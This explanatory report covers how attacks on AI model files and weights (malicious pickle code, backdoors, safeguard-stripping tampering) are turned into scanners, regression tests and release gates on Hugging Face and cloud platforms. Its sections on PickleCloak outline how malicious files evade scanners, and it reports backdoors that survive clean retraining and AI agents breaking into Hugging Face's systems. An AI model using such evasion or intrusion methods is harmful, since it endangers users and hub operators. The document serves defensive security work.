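# Turning published attacks on model weights into standing defensive evaluations

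## What counts as an attack on model weights, and what is a standing evaluation?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Researchers regularly publish attacks that hide code in the files that store the weights, plant concealed behaviour in the weights themselves, or alter them to remove the model's safeguards. Each paper demonstrates a weakness once, on the models available to its authors. It protects later users only if somebody turns the attack into a standing evaluation, which is a check that runs again on each new model or version. Software engineers have long done this with ordinary bugs, but the practice is much newer for model weights.

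### How developers store and share weights

Some developers keep their models' weights private and let users query the models only over the internet. Others let anyone download the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls downloadable models "open-weight". It avoids calling most of them "open source" because their developers do not release the training code or data.

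People usually get open-weight models from a model hub, a site that hosts and distributes model files. Hugging Face (2026), which runs one of the most popular hubs, reported 13 million users in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026*. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (theCUBE Research, 2026) reports that the number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, a net gain of more than 2,000 a day.

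Users download models as files, and the file format affects security. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formats that store code from formats that store data. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores code, so opening a pickle file can execute instructions that its author put there. Safetensors holds only numbers and metadata, so loading a safetensors file is not meant to run anything. Some formats also hold everything a program needs to rebuild the model, while others hold only the weights and require the user to supply the model's definition.

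Storing a model in a data format does not guarantee that it is safe to load, because a program still has to unpack the file and build a model from it. A flaw in these steps, called the loading path, can cause the program to treat data as commands. Digregorio and colleagues looked for such flaws in tools that advertise security and can restore a complete model. They found six previously undisclosed flaws, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code on the user's machine.

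Model weights are harder to check than source code, which a person can read line by line. No individual weight means "refuse this request" or "obey this phrase". Running the model reveals its behaviour only on the inputs someone tries, and without the training data a user cannot trace where an odd behaviour came from. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites research showing that hidden triggers are indistinguishable from natural features of the training data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

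### Three kinds of attack

It helps to ask of any attack what the attacker changes and who suffers for it.

**Harmful code in the model file** runs on the computer of whoever loads the model, possibly before the model produces any output. An attacker can add this code without changing the model's behaviour, so the model may work exactly as advertised. Pickle scanning, the most common automatic check on model hubs, addresses this threat. So does the move to safetensors, although the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a safe file format does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself.

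In a **backdoor attack**, the attacker changes the weights so that the model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The victims are the developers who build on the model and the people who use their products. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers continued training backdoored AI agents on entirely clean data. The backdoors survived, while the agents' success at their ordinary tasks at first went up, so performance scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

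**Removal of safeguards.** In this case, the person who alters the weights holds them openly and is not a victim of the attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the internal signals that pass through it as it runs. Often the aim is a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the harm falls on third parties. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *TamperBench* also counts accidental tampering, in which developers retrain a model for an innocent purpose and unknowingly weaken its safeguards.

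Who can usefully check for an attack depends on whom it harms. A person who downloads a model has every reason to scan it for hidden code or a backdoor. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards can't be expected to test for the result, so the developer has to do so by attacking the model itself before releasing the weights.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. *GrayShield* (2026) concerns malware that an attacker stores inside the weights, where small changes to millions of numbers barely affect the model's accuracy. This malware has the same victim as harmful code in a file, but it is in the weights, like a backdoor, so a scanner that looks for suspicious commands in the file's structure is not designed to detect it. Casper and colleagues count inserting backdoors as a form of tampering. Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates flaws in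 files and formats from manipulation of weights, much like the division above, but allows for hidden triggers in both groups. Theft of private weights is a different problem, since the thief takes a secret from the developer and need not alter anything.

### Regression tests, scanners and release gates

A standing evaluation is a check repeated on new models or versions, unlike an experiment run for a single paper. It takes three main forms, and ordinary software has good examples of two of them.

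The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added a test that would expose it. Suppose a query returns the wrong total. A developer corrects the code, then adds the query and its right answer to the test suite, which checks it from then on. If a later change brings the error back, the test fails. This stored case is a **regression test**, and SQLite has many thousands of them.

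The international testing standard quoted in imbus's glossary entry *regression testing* covers rerunning such tests after changes to the environment the software runs in, as well as to the software itself. This also applies to models, because an unchanged file can become dangerous when a new version of the loading software reads it differently.

SQLite's developers also require every test to pass, on several platforms, before each release. That makes the test suite a **release gate**, which is a check that blocks or delays publication if it fails. Before an ordinary change, the developers typically run about 300,000 quick cases, which takes a few minutes. They run the larger set of about 248 million tests only before a release.

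A **file scanner** inspects a model file for harmful code before anyone uses it. Many scanners use a denylist, a list of functions to flag, so they miss a dangerous function until someone adds it. An allowlist names the only functions a file may use. It stops unfamiliar attacks, but also harmless files that do something unusual. A new paper fits most directly into a denylist, since it may supply the missing entry.

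Release gates for models are less settled. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, propose one with three outcomes. The developer releases a model in the green zone in full, gives one in the yellow zone a restricted or gradual release, and suspends the release of one in the red zone. They want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, architecture, tool access or manner of release. Repeating the tests would make the gate a standing evaluation.

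The comparison with SQLite is limited because a database query has a right answer, whereas a model's safeguards hold up to some degree against some amount of effort. Somebody must decide how much resistance is enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release decisions therefore need concrete, testable safety criteria instead of general principles.

### From a paper to a consequence

Turning a published attack into lasting protection takes work from several parties, and the process can fail at any step. After researchers publish a paper, someone has to produce a sample (a file, an altered model or a script) that reproduces the attack on demand. Someone then has to build that sample into a tool. Finally, a hub or developer has to run the tool routinely, and there has to be some consequence for models that fail.

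Turning a published attack into a working sample can be difficult. Researchers may withhold their materials for fear of misuse, or describe the method in too little detail for anyone to repeat it. Even a fully described attack may not reproduce well, because results in this field depend heavily on settings. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile retraining, while outside teams who attack the same kinds of defence usually break them within several hundred steps. A test that copies only a paper's original set-up would therefore also overstate the defence's resistance.

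A sample shows one instance of an attack on one model, but a tool has to recognise variants and work on models that weren't in the original study. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt a range of published tampering attacks so that a single script can run them against any compatible model. Earlier papers had not made this possible, as each used its own attacks and measures. Detection tools also have to avoid false alarms. *Malice in Agentland* tested a prominent method for spotting suspicious changes in weights without ideal data to calibrate it, and frequent false alarms obscured the real attacks.

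*From tool to routine use.* One obstacle to routine evaluation is the amount of computing it takes. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine attacks and searched through 40 configurations for each pairing, or roughly 7,500 runs. A developer could do this kind of testing for one important model, but no hub could do it for nearly three million repositories. Another obstacle is habit. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile retraining before release. Among hubs, Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face scans every upload automatically, while Kaggle, Google's hub, does not publicly document any malware scanning of the models its users contribute.

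A failed check may lead to a warning label, a blocked download, a delayed release or no action. The check has little effect if users can dismiss the warning, or if a developer sets the passing threshold after seeing the score. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* found no standard way of verifying a model's integrity across platforms, so a file that one platform removes may remain available on another.

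### Error rates and coverage lag

Three quantities describe how well a check works and how soon it arrives:

False-positive rate = harmless models flagged ÷ all harmless models checked

False-negative rate = harmful models passed ÷ all harmful models checked

Coverage lag = date of the first public standing check that covers a technique − date of the technique's publication

On a large hub, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose 300 of 2.96 million repositories are harmful, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It finds 270 harmful repositories and raises about 29,600 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is genuine. Reviewers given such a list will soon stop reading it. Where a check produces a score, as tampering tests do, moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases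 missed detections, and vice versa.

Testers measure the false-negative rate on collections of known attacks because nobody can count harmful models that nobody has recognised, so the true rate may be higher. If no public check covers a technique yet, its coverage lag is known only as a minimum that grows each day. Averaging only the techniques that have a check therefore leaves out the slowest cases and makes defenders look faster than they are.

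### Why the timing of a check matters

Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI controlled the only copy, so it was able to restore the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hub can delete its own copy of a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but deletion does not remove copies on private machines or other sites. A developer can also publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

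A late check therefore helps more against some attacks than others. If a scanner learns to recognise a malicious file a month after its upload, the hub can still protect everyone who has not yet loaded it. Finding a backdoor late also helps new users, but other developers may already have built on the affected model and passed the backdoor along. A late check helps least against tampering, because the people who want to remove the safeguards already have the weights and will keep them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes every action before release more important.

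Developers can also release a model in stages, which gives them time to act on a failed test. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how the company released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

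## How do model hubs scan files, and what happens to a flagged one?

Almost anyone can upload a model to a public hub, so hubs distribute many files from people they know nothing about. Hugging Face runs several scanners on these files but normally publishes the findings as warnings, and users can still download a file labeled "unsafe". Some cloud companies that offer the same models are stricter. Google refuses to deploy a model that Hugging Face's scanners have found unsafe, and Microsoft excludes pickle files from one of its model collections.

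### How a scanner reads a pickle file

Most instructions in a pickle file do routine work, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. The dangerous ones tell Python to import a function that is already on the user's computer and call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can refer to functions by name but cannot contain their definitions. An attacker therefore has to name existing functions, and most scanners look for those names.

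The scanner first has to find the file's pickle instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model file may be an archive with these instructions stored somewhere inside it, and that each software framework locates them in its own way. A scanner that searches differently from the framework can miss instructions that will run when the user loads the model.

After finding the instructions, the scanner reads them one at a time without running them. Hugging Face does this with a tool that comes with Python. The scanner notes every function the file would import and compares the names with its lists. ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist, while Fickling, made by the security company Trail of Bits, relies on an allowlist. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

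Suppose a file imports three functions. One rebuilds a table of numbers and is on the allowlist. Another sends commands to the operating system and is on the denylist. The third comes from a little-known library and is on neither list. A scanner with only a denylist would let the third function through, and one with only an allowlist would flag it. A scanner with both lists can give it an intermediate label, so users know to look more closely.

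The scan result depends on which functions the file imports, not on what it does with them. Qin and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose Python function that many harmless object-detection models need during loading but attackers can misuse. A scanner that checks only function names has to treat both uses alike. *SafePickle* (2026) gives this as one reason scanners often label harmless models as malicious.

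### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to the July 2026 version of its *Malware Scanning*. The scan can take a few minutes, and the file has no badge until it finishes. A missing badge can also mean the scan failed, so users can't tell a delay from an error.

In March 2025, the same page of Hugging Face's documentation listed both commits and visits to a repository's page as triggers for scanning. The later version lists only commits, and it does not mention rescanning existing files when the scanners' rules change. Without rescanning, a file uploaded before the scanners had a rule for its attack could keep its clean label.

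Two of the scanners have been part of Hugging Face's own system for years. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program from Cisco, checks files of every type. PickleScan checks pickle files and lists their imports. Cisco has updated ClamAV to detect dangerous loading instructions in common model formats, and now provides the scanning for every public file on the hub. Hugging Face's page on pickle still carries an outdated warning that ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits.

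Three outside companies supply further results:

- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks files in public repositories. It covers pickle, Keras (the format of a popular framework for building models) and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for the product.
- JFrog's scanner also examines the code it finds inside a model file. Hugging Face explains in its page on JFrog that code in model files is not always malicious, and that the company designed the scanner to reduce false alarms.
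- VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, joined in October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) describes how its results appear on the pages of individual files, including datasets, with a link to a full public report.

Digregorio and colleagues cite Hugging Face figures showing that by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Guardian also reports some features that are merely risky, so not all of these issues were malware. For example, it flagged a harmless Keras model made by Digregorio and colleagues because the model contained a type of component that can hold code.

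Visitors to a repository see the imports listed beside each pickle file, with suspicious ones highlighted. They also see a general warning if any file has failed a scan. For example, Hugging Face's test repository *unsafe-model* has the notice "This model has 1 file scanned as unsafe" above its file list.

When the scanners disagree, Hugging Face shows the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one Keras attack that only Protect AI recognised, and Hugging Face still labelled the file "Unsafe". However, a false alarm from any one scanner also becomes the hub's overall result. Hugging Face also labelled their harmless Keras models with the risky component "Unsafe", after JFrog wrongly reported malicious code in them.

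### Who decides what happens to a flagged file

An "unsafe" label does not by itself remove a file or block its download. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to delete the suspicious file, after which the repository is shown as safe again. It tells users they are responsible for checking whether a file is safe, and calls its lists of safe and unsafe imports "best-effort". In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, a thread on the company's forum, Harsh12 asked whether an unsafe file might get an account closed and was told that the label is only a warning to users and the owner.

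Many people never see the warning, because developers often load a model with a line of code that downloads it without opening its page on the hub. Protect AI, which sells its own scanner, complained in an article from 2024 or earlier that Hugging Face gave no warning in such cases. The hub may have changed since, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) also describes the protection as slight, because the hub's scanners warn people browsing it with "a little tag" next to the file.

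Hugging Face removes malicious repositories, but in the public cases its staff acted after outsiders reported a problem. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports finding four samples of real malware and passing them to the company's security team. The same team took down a fake OpenAI repository in May 2026, described below, after a security company reported it. Scanner labels therefore do not replace human judgement in deciding what to remove.

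Owners who believe a label is wrong have less guidance. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owner of several flagged repositories asked how to report a mistake. The person who replied knew of no procedure and pointed to the email address on the pickle scanning page.

### What the labels looked like in 2026

Qin and colleagues carried out a census of popular models on Hugging Face, collecting 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Despite the move to safer formats, 929 of them (9.3 per cent) contained pickle files.

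The team found 10,125 files whose extensions suggested they might use pickle. Hugging Face had a valid scan result for 8,859 of these. The team tested the rest and confirmed that a further 685 were pickle files; 580 were not, and one was inaccessible.

| Hugging Face result | Pickle files | Owner of the most popular example | Monthly downloads |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Safe | 5,840 | OpenAI | 7.2 million |
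| Caution | 2,998 | NVIDIA | 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | BoltzGen | 0.6 million |
| No valid result | 685 | IBM Granite | 2.6 million |

About a third of the files with a result had the label "caution". A warning this common does little to help users choose between models, particularly when it appears on files from companies such as NVIDIA. Seven per cent of all the confirmed pickle files had no valid result, including one from IBM with millions of downloads a month.

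The "unsafe" label does not block downloads. One of the 21 files with this label belonged to a model with about 600,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were object-detection models that used the ambiguous Python function mentioned earlier. Hugging Face might hesitate to block every file with this label, because doing so would have disrupted the users of these 21 harmless files without stopping any malware in the sample.

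The researchers also inspected the 685 files without a result and found no malicious behaviour. This is reassuring about popular models, but an attacker's new upload would usually have too few downloads to be included in the census. The researchers did not manually inspect the files labelled "safe", so some of those could still be harmful.

Strict blocking on the user's own computer has a similar drawback. A restricted loader opens a pickle file but refuses to use any function outside an allowlist. PyTorch, a widely used framework, includes one. Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which another restricted loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. A restricted loader can protect a user who has never seen the hub's warning, but anyone who needs a rejected model has to find another way to open it.

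### When "safe" means that nobody checked

A clean result is useful only if the scanner understood the file. Digregorio and colleagues tested scanners in 2025 by uploading attacks on two model formats, with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded them several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanners' makers had had some time to respond.

Two of the attacks used Skops, a format for sharing models built with the popular Python library scikit-learn. None of the four scanners then on the hub supported it, but the results did not make this clear:

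| Scanner | Result for both Skops attacks |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | Not a pickle |
| ClamAV | No issue |
| Protect AI | No issue |
| JFrog | Not a model |
| **Hugging Face's overall label** | **Safe** |

"Not a pickle" was accurate but irrelevant to whether the file was dangerous, and "Not a model" was wrong. "No issue" was the most misleading, since users would naturally read it as the result of a relevant check. Hugging Face's rule of showing the most severe result did not help, because no scanner had returned a severe one. Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 and has promoted it as a secure way to share models, so it could not easily have overlooked the format.

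File extensions caused a related problem. When the researchers gave a malicious pickle file the extension that Skops normally uses, PickleScan reported that it was not a pickle. The scanner detected the threat when they gave the same file a common pickle extension. Hugging Face still labelled the disguised file "Unsafe" because two other scanners, Protect AI and JFrog, recognised it despite its extension.

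Another upload stayed in JFrog's queue indefinitely and never received an overall label, even after the team uploaded it again. A blank label was less misleading than calling the file safe, but hubs could go further and show "unsupported format" or "scan incomplete". Digregorio and colleagues also recommend more transparent labels.

The wording matters because scanners affect how much people trust a hub. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub with integrated scanners. The team recruited this small sample through social media and professional contacts, so the proportion may not hold more widely. Still, a user reassured by scanning in general could easily take a "Safe" label at face value.

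### Hubs and cloud platforms compared

Other public hubs document less scanning than Hugging Face. Kaggle relies on standard model formats and on its online notebooks, which run code on Kaggle's computers, isolated from the user's machine. This isolation cannot protect someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. Google's TensorFlow Hub moved its models to Kaggle in 2023. PyTorch Hub is riskier by design because it fetches a repository from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and runs its Python code to load the model. Digregorio and colleagues found no automated security scanning on PyTorch Hub. It is unclear from public information whether ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, scans uploaded models.

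Cloud platforms run models for customers on their own computers, so they can refuse to run a model without deleting it from the hub it came from.

Model Garden, Google's catalogue of models for cloud customers, blocks the deployment of any model that Hugging Face's scans have found unsafe, according to Google Cloud's *Explore models*. Customers can still deploy a model marked as suspicious, although Google recommends a thorough review first. Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models* adds that Google checks the repositories with Hugging Face's malware scanner every day and immediately removes any flagged model from its gallery. Google does not guarantee that the remaining models are free of malicious code.

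Google's policy uses Hugging Face's warning as a release gate, and the daily check makes it a standing evaluation. Google is therefore also exposed to the scanners' mistakes. A false alarm that Hugging Face's users can ignore may stop a Google customer from deploying the model, and an attack that the scanners miss can pass both companies' checks.

In *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft says it scans the "highest-visibility models" in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue (now Microsoft Foundry) before release and marks them as scanned on their information pages. The scans look for malware, known and unknown software flaws, and signs of corruption in the model's components. For DeepSeek R1, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and attack the system. The company acknowledges that no scan can detect everything, but does not say what happens to a model that fails.

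Microsoft also lists "backdoor detection" among these scans, but the term here means searching for code that runs unexpectedly or contacts other computers, not for a hidden trigger in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the two problems and recommends malware scanning only for the first.

Scanning only high-visibility models leaves out much of the catalogue. Dang, an executive at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote a 2024 post on Microsoft's site about HiddenLayer's role in the scanning. At that time, HiddenLayer did not scan models that Microsoft imported directly from Hugging Face or models that customers had trained further.

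Microsoft and Hugging Face have since introduced a stricter process for a selection of popular models. *Hugging Face Models on Foundry Managed Compute* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a collection that accepts only safetensors files. The two companies also fix or exclude models that need custom Python code from their repositories to load. They allow exceptions only after rigorous review. Microsoft then copies the weights to its own storage, so customers do not fetch them from Hugging Face each time they deploy a model.

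This process does not admit pickle files, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging them. That is practical for a collection of several thousand models, but a hub with millions would have to reject many harmless ones. Businesses can also set their own limits. Cisco offers its customers a tool that blocks access to models on Hugging Face when it finds a potential threat.

### Harmful code outside the weights

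Even a perfect scanner for weight files would not have stopped the best-known malware case on Hugging Face in 2026. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script from the repository.

This script caused the harm. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the script first produced fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. On Windows computers, it then fetched further instructions from another website and installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the final program was not in the repository, the attackers could replace it without uploading anything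 new to Hugging Face, and scanning only at each commit would not catch the change.

The repository became the top trending entry on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures. All but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names following two simple patterns, which suggests a program created the accounts. The number of victims is unknown.

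Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also identified six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script that fetched its instructions from the same address. All six had been uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks before the removal. HiddenLayer does not report how Hugging Face's scanners had labelled any of these files. ClamAV should have checked the scripts, since it scans every type of file, but the attackers had kept the most recognisable malware elsewhere.

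Safetensors would not have prevented this attack either, because users ran the script separately from any weights. Genuine models can have the same weakness if their weights are in a safe format but come with custom Python loading code for users to run. This is why Microsoft and Hugging Face inspect whole repositories for their joint collection.

Datasets can carry attacks too, and those attacks can target the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into the company's systems in July. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's software for processing uploads, which let the intruders run code on one of its computers and steal credentials. Hugging Face closed both routes and found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models.

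## How does a published attack become a scanner rule?

Scanner makers learn of new attacks on model files from outside researchers, who may report them privately or submit them to programmes that pay for such findings. Some companies also employ their own researchers to look for weaknesses, and many projects publish advisories that describe a flaw and list the affected versions. The same research can lead to very different results depending on who receives it, as happened with PickleCloak, a study of pickle scanners.

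### What PickleCloak found

The PickleCloak tool searches for ways to get a malicious pickle file past a scanner. Liu, Meng and colleagues used it in *The Art of Hide and Seek* (preprint August 2025, published at USENIX Security 2026) for what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem.

The team investigated where pickle instructions can hide and which functions they can call. It examined how five frameworks (NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow with Keras, and NVIDIA's NeMo) load models, and found 22 loading paths that end with the framework running pickle instructions. To find functions, it ran an automated search through Python's built-in libraries and three popular add-on libraries. A language model helped work out which candidates an attacker could misuse. After some further searching by hand, the team had 133 usable functions.

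The researchers then tested four scanners: the open-source PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online scanner. They tested hiding places and functions separately. To test hiding places, they used a notorious function that any scanner should flag, so a miss meant the scanner had not found or read the instructions. To test functions, they used ordinary pickle files that all four scanners can read, so a miss meant the scanner had no rule for the function. They also made malformed files that cause a scanner to stop with an error.

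| What the researchers tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Loading paths | 22 | Every scanner missed 19 |
| Malformed files that stop the scanner | 9 | Every scanner missed 7 |
| Usable functions | 133 | The best scanner missed 89 per cent |

Protect AI's scanner did best in both main tests, but it handled only three of the loading paths, and not all of those completely. It recognised about 15 of the 133 functions, and the other scanners recognised almost none.

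The researchers deliberately looked for functions outside the familiar list of dangerous ones. An ordinary attacker may use a familiar one, so the 89 per cent figure is not the share of real malware that the scanner misses. The researchers also examined the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found no sign of the new techniques.

### How the affected organisations responded

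Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of both the scanners and the frameworks:

| Recipient | Response |
|---|---|
| Protect AI | Paid $12,000 in bounties and updated its online scanner |
| Keras | Closed one loading path in version 3.9.0 |
| NVIDIA | Fixed one loading path in NeMo and deferred another for a year |
| TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models | Called the behaviour an intentional feature |
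| PickleScan | Acknowledged the report, with repairs still under way when the researchers finished the paper |

Protect AI only had to change its own rules, and it blocked the reported functions outright, even though a harmless model might use one of them. The framework developers had a harder choice, because closing a loading path can stop existing models from working. NVIDIA acknowledged the remaining flaw in NeMo but told the researchers it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". It entered the flaw in a risk register, with management's approval, and planned to reconsider it after a year.

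NeMo's developers made a similar choice about a broader defence, PyTorch's restricted loader, which blocks the attacks in the study. PyTorch 2.6 turned the loader on by default, but NeMo turns it off so that its own models still load.

A fix in a framework protects everyone who installs the new version, whichever scanner they use. If the developers leave a loading path open, as TorchServe's did, users depend on scanners being updated to check that path.

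PickleScan's maintainer repaired part of the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) describes a flaw in how PickleScan and ModelScan read pickle instructions, which also affected Hugging Face's online scanner. The flaw appears to match one of PickleCloak's findings, and PickleScan 0.0.27 fixed it. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues reported that PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling still could not scan any of their samples based on PickleCloak's loading paths.

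### How bounty reports reach Hugging Face's scanners

Liu and colleagues earned the $12,000 through Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting security flaws in AI software. Protect AI opened a Huntr programme for model files in October 2024, when it began scanning files on Hugging Face. Huntr's *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* lists rewards of up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for one in any other format. Huntr aims to review each report within 45 days. The programme also accepts reports of backdoors, which it defines broadly as malicious functions hidden in a model.

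According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company had received more than 200 of these reports by April 2025 and built the findings into Guardian, its commercial scanner, which applies them automatically to files on Hugging Face. Its own researchers also look for new attacks. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the company added four detection modules, including one for archives that can write files to a user's computer as they unpack and one for suspicious code in Joblib models.

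These figures come from the company that sells the scanner. Readers cannot tell from them how many of the 200 reports described different attacks, or how well the resulting rules work on variants. In PickleCloak's independent comparison, Guardian did better than the other three scanners but still missed most of the functions.

Reporting an attack privately can let a scanner detect it before it is published. Protect AI says Guardian was already warning Hugging Face users about models affected by a serious Keras flaw, reported through Huntr, before the flaw became public. If so, the coverage lag for that attack was negative. But other scanner makers may not learn of an attack until someone publishes it, and Huntr's terms don't promise a publication date or a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

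Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting a flaw to the maintainers of the shared software. In *PickleFuzzer*, Applegate and Kellas (2026) looked for disagreements between Python's three programs for reading pickle files. Two of them load the file, while the third only lists its instructions. PickleScan and ModelScan rely on the third, so they can misjudge a file when that program reads it differently from the other two.

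PickleFuzzer generates random pickle files, runs each one through all three programs, and compares the errors they raise and the data they hold at the end. It found 14 disagreements, four of which could help a malicious file evade a scanner. Applegate and Kellas reported those four to Huntr, which paid $750, and all 14 to the Python Software Foundation. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time of the paper. Fixing the shared program can help every scanner that uses it, without each maintainer having to write a rule. Python's developers could also rerun PickleFuzzer on each new version, which would make it a standing evaluation.

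Huntr, which the security company Palo Alto Networks acquired in July 2025, stopped taking reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 to concentrate on hacking competitions. It said it would keep any report still unprocessed after 31 July private, so other developers cannot use those reports to write tests. The model-file programme stayed open, although Huntr plans to turn it into a competition too. Researchers who find flaws in a framework's loading software now need to contact the framework's developers or use another service.

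### Counting PickleScan's advisories

PickleScan is a free tool with few contributors, and anyone can look up its known flaws. Snyk, a security company, lists 63 vulnerabilities on its page about the tool, *picklescan*. None of them affects version 1.0.5, released on 1 July 2026.

Other databases give different totals. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, which uses data from the CVE Program, lists 58 CVE records since 2025. stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* listed only 22 in mid-2026. One likely reason is that a flaw can get its CVE number long after its advisory is published. For example, Vulners' *CVE-2025-71322* (2026) records that VulnCheck, an outside security company, reported a PickleScan flaw to the CVE list in June 2026, almost six months after the advisory. PickleScan's users already had a fix by then.

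The 63 entries cover fewer than 63 separate flaws. The public database OSV contains two advisories about the same missing function, *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) and *GHSA-vqmv-47xg-9wpr* (2025), which appeared two minutes apart on 29 December 2025.

The simplest way to turn a published attack into a scanner rule is to add an entry to the scanner's denylist. For example, players in HeroCTF 2025, a hacking contest, had to get a malicious file past the latest versions of PickleScan and Fickling. The organisers had one function in mind, but some players found others. PickleScan labelled the intended function "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" because it was missing from the denylist. The advisory proposed adding a single entry for it.

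University researchers and commercial competitors also report gaps. OSV's *GHSA-cffc-mxrf-mhh4* (2025) credits a researcher at Tsinghua University and a colleague with finding another missing function. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three flaws that its research team found and resolved with PickleScan's maintainer. JFrog supplies its own scanner to Hugging Face, so it competes with PickleScan, which is free.

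One release can deal with many reports. Snyk lists 20 known vulnerabilities in PickleScan 0.0.32 and nine in the next version, 0.0.33. PickleScan's maintainer released both within six weeks.

The number of advisories about a scanner partly reflects how closely people have examined it. Researchers can read PickleScan's code, test it on their own computers and publish what they find. Its long list of advisories therefore does not prove that it is worse than other scanners, and ModelScan missed at least as many of PickleCloak's functions.

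### Do fixes come with stored tests?

The picklescan repository has written instructions for updating its denylist. When someone reports a missing function, the developer must:

1. Create a sample pickle file that reproduces the problem.
2. Add a test that states what the scanner should report for that file.
3. Run the test and confirm that it fails.
4. Add the function to the denylist and confirm that the test now passes.

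These are regression tests in the strict sense, because the sample stays in the repository. Confirming that the test fails before the fix also matters, because the scanner might already recognise the sample for some other reason. The test would then pass even if the new rule did nothing.

In the instructions' example, the sample file has the same name as the advisory, so anyone can trace the test back to the original report. The instructions are evidence of the project's policy, but they do not establish that the developers followed it for all 63 entries. The procedure covers only the denylist. A flaw in a loading path may require both a test sample and new code to unpack the file.

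One scanner's stored tests can also help other scanners. In January 2026, *Add comprehensive test coverage for attack vectors and CVE patterns* (dguido, 2026) proposed adding 362 tests to Fickling, which then had 65. The proposal borrows patterns from PickleScan's tests and includes cases based on three published flaws in PickleScan. Another 165 or so tests use harmless files to catch changes that would cause false alarms. The proposal was still awaiting approval after revisions in February.

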